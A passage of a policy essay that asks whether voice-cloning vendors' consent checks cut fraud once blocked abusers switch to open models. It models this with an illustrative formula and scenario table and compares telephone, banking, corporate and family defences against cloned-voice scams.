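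Research on ordinary crime gives some reason to doubt that displacement is usually complete. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects in 2009 and found displacement in 26% of the observations. In about as many, crime fell outside the project's target. But most of the projects protected physical places, and moving to an unfamiliar neighbourhood takes more effort and risk than downloading a file. The findings are a reason not to assume that every blocked abuser switches to a downloadable model, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

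### A model of displacement

A simple formula combines the three claims:

reduction in abuse = s × b × (1 − d × r)

Here *s* is the share of abuse that uses vendors, *b* is the share of that abuse that vendors' controls block, *d* is the share of blocked abusers who switch, and *r* is their success rate after switching divided by their rate before.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose there are 100 cases of abuse, 60 of which involve vendors' tools. Controls block 80% of those, or 48 cases. If half the blocked abusers switch to downloadable models and are 90% as successful with them, about 22 of the blocked cases still happen. The controls therefore prevent about 26 of the original 100.

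| Assumption | s | b | d | r | Change in abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of blocked abusers switch | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −26% |
| Nearly all switch and do just as well | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −5% |
| Most abuse already uses open models | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −9% |
| Controls are weak | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −10% |
| Nearly all switch and do better than before | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | +4% |

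In the last row, controls make matters slightly worse because they push abusers towards a tool with no limits. Abusers would have to switch at a very high rate and gain something real from switching, but that isn't impossible for a gang that makes thousands of calls.

By the same formula, one vendor can do little alone. If a vendor accounts for a quarter of vendor-based abuse and blocks 80% of it, *b* is 0.2 for the whole market. Blocked customers can move to a competitor as well as to an open model, so *d* should cover both. If 90% of them move and carry on as effectively as before, total abuse falls by about 1%.

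Averages can hide a difference between how much the number of frauds falls and how much the losses fall. With *s* still at 0.6 and *b* at 0.8, suppose that casual abusers account for 80% of blocked cases and professional gangs for the rest. If 30% of the casual abusers switch and are 70% as successful, while 95% of the gangs switch and do as well as before, the number of cases falls by 31%. But if the gangs cause 80% of the losses, losses fall by only about 10%. Vendor controls could therefore protect many people from pranks and clumsy scams while barely reducing the total losses in the FBI's annual report.

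Nobody has measured any of the four inputs for real abuse. Independent tests give a rough idea of how often particular controls fail, but testers may not behave like fraudsters. Senator Hassan asked ElevenLabs how many unauthorised cloning attempts it had detected before a clone existed and how many only afterwards. The answer would give an estimate of *b* for one company, but the estimate would be optimistic because it would leave out clones the company never noticed.

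Voice quality tests suggest that *r* may be close to 1 for people who get a good open model working. A slightly worse voice might not make a scam much less effective, since persuasiveness mattered most in Heiding's phishing experiment. Live calls could reduce *r* because they are harder to set up.

There is no comparable evidence for *d*, the largest contributor to the gap between the 26% and 5% results. Police could help by recording which cloning software they find on seized computers, and researchers could ask convicted offenders what they did after a vendor refused them. If several large vendors introduced consent checks at about the same time, researchers could compare reports of scams that need a particular person's voice with reports of scams that don't. If only reports of the first kind fell, that would suggest that many blocked abusers had given up.

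### Should vendors bother?

People have argued that controls are futile for almost as long as cheap vendors have existed. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023) pointed out that paywalls "aren't an impediment" because free open-source tools were available. Associated Press reporters used a free online model to imitate the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence within minutes. Hafiz Malik, an engineering professor who studies deepfakes, said "We can't do it" about putting the genie back in the bottle.

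Open models have improved so much since then that this argument is stronger today, at least as a claim about what abusers can do. Its opponents also tend to overlook the burden on honest customers, which is the same whether a consent check prevents 26% of abuse or 5%. At 5%, a vendor could reasonably ask whether the check prevents enough abuse to justify the customers it wrongly refuses. But the reporters' experiment showed only that a motivated professional could find a free tool, and a free tool that runs on someone else's website can have controls too.

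Consumer Reports accepts part of the futility argument. Grace Gedye, who wrote its study of six cloning products, acknowledged that open-source software complicates matters but told Claburn of The Register that it was still worth pressing American companies to do better. The obvious reason is that convenience attracts people. Rahul Sood of Pindrop says in Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* that the commercial cloning services his company tracks are often "very easy to use". If easy tools bring new people into fraud, as Europol believes, removing the easiest ones should keep some out. This reasoning weakens as open models become simpler to use.

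Others would put more effort into the stages of a scam that follow voice cloning. Ferraro's recommendations to the Senate begin with public education through places older people already trust, such as senior centres, pharmacies and houses of worship, followed by better coordination between agencies. Winters wants action against AI companies but also describes a "scam stack" around them, in which data brokers help fraudsters choose victims, telephone and advertising services deliver the scam, and banks and payment companies move the money. A fraudster who switches to an open model still needs most of these services.

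### What other defences cover

Unlike vendor controls, the defences used by telephone networks, banks and families don't depend on where the clone came from, and most would also work against a human impressionist.

| Defence | What it can stop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor controls | Scams, fake political clips and unauthorised commercial use made with that vendor | Clones from other sources |
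| Blocking falsified phone numbers | Calls that display a trusted or local number they don't come from | Calls from genuine numbers or messaging apps |
| Bank questions and delays | Large transfers and withdrawals | Victims who ignore the warning or pay another way |
| Calling back on a known number | Impersonation of relatives, colleagues and officials | Panic, or a real person who doesn't answer |
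| Family code word | Impersonation of relatives | Families must agree on it beforehand and remember it |

Telephone companies could act against a lot of fraud. Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025, with a median loss of $1,835, the highest for any method of contact, according to FTC figures that Altwlkany and colleagues cite. Since 2021, US rules have required STIR/SHAKEN, a system that uses digital certificates to confirm that a caller is entitled to use the number shown on the screen. It can't fully authenticate calls that start abroad or pass through older equipment, and robocallers have adapted to exploit these gaps. US robocalls averaged 2.56 billion a month in 2025, the most since 2019.

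Displacement therefore affects the alternatives too. Callers who can't fake a number one way find another, just as a refused customer can find another model. Altwlkany and colleagues judge the system ineffective, though the high number of robocalls doesn't prove that it achieved nothing, since there might have been more without it.

Since November 2025, Italian telephone operators have rejected an average of 7.5 million calls a day from abroad that falsely display Italian numbers. That must prevent some fraud, but the figure has the same weakness as a vendor's count of banned accounts. It includes repeated attempts and doesn't show how many callers later got through with a genuine foreign number.

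Banks get involved later, when the victim is about to pay. One Consumer Reports member in New York went to withdraw $5,000 for a grandson who had supposedly been in a car accident. The teller said it was a scam, but the member was sure of the voice and didn't believe her. A short compulsory delay might work better than a warning here, because it would give the family time to reach the real grandson, but it would also hold up people with genuine emergencies.

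Britain gives banks a financial reason to stop fraudulent transfers. Since October 2024, they have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The rule applies regardless of how the fraudster produced the voice. It doesn't cover cash, cryptocurrency or payments abroad, so fraudsters have an incentive to ask for those instead.

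Companies can protect themselves with a rule against making payments based on a call alone. In early 2024, a British multinational reported that an employee had sent $25.6 million after a video meeting with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and others. The employee made fifteen transfers, and a call to the real chief financial officer before any of them could have exposed the fraud. The rule has to cover requests from senior staff too, because those are the requests a fraudster will imitate.

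Families can do much the same for free. Steve Grobman of the security company McAfee recommends agreeing on a code word, which a fraudster is unlikely to know. Another Consumer Reports member, in Minnesota, heard what sounded like their daughter crying, opened a location-sharing app and saw that she was at home. But training helps only if people remember it while they are frightened. A member with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence still fell for a call from a supposed nephew who knew family details.

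None of these habits would have helped the school principal whose voice the athletic director cloned, because there was no payment to delay and nobody to call back. Nor would they help a narrator whose voice is used in an audiobook without permission. A vendor's consent check could prevent either clone, unless the person making it used another source. To guard against swatting, emergency dispatchers need their own ways to verify a report before sending armed police.
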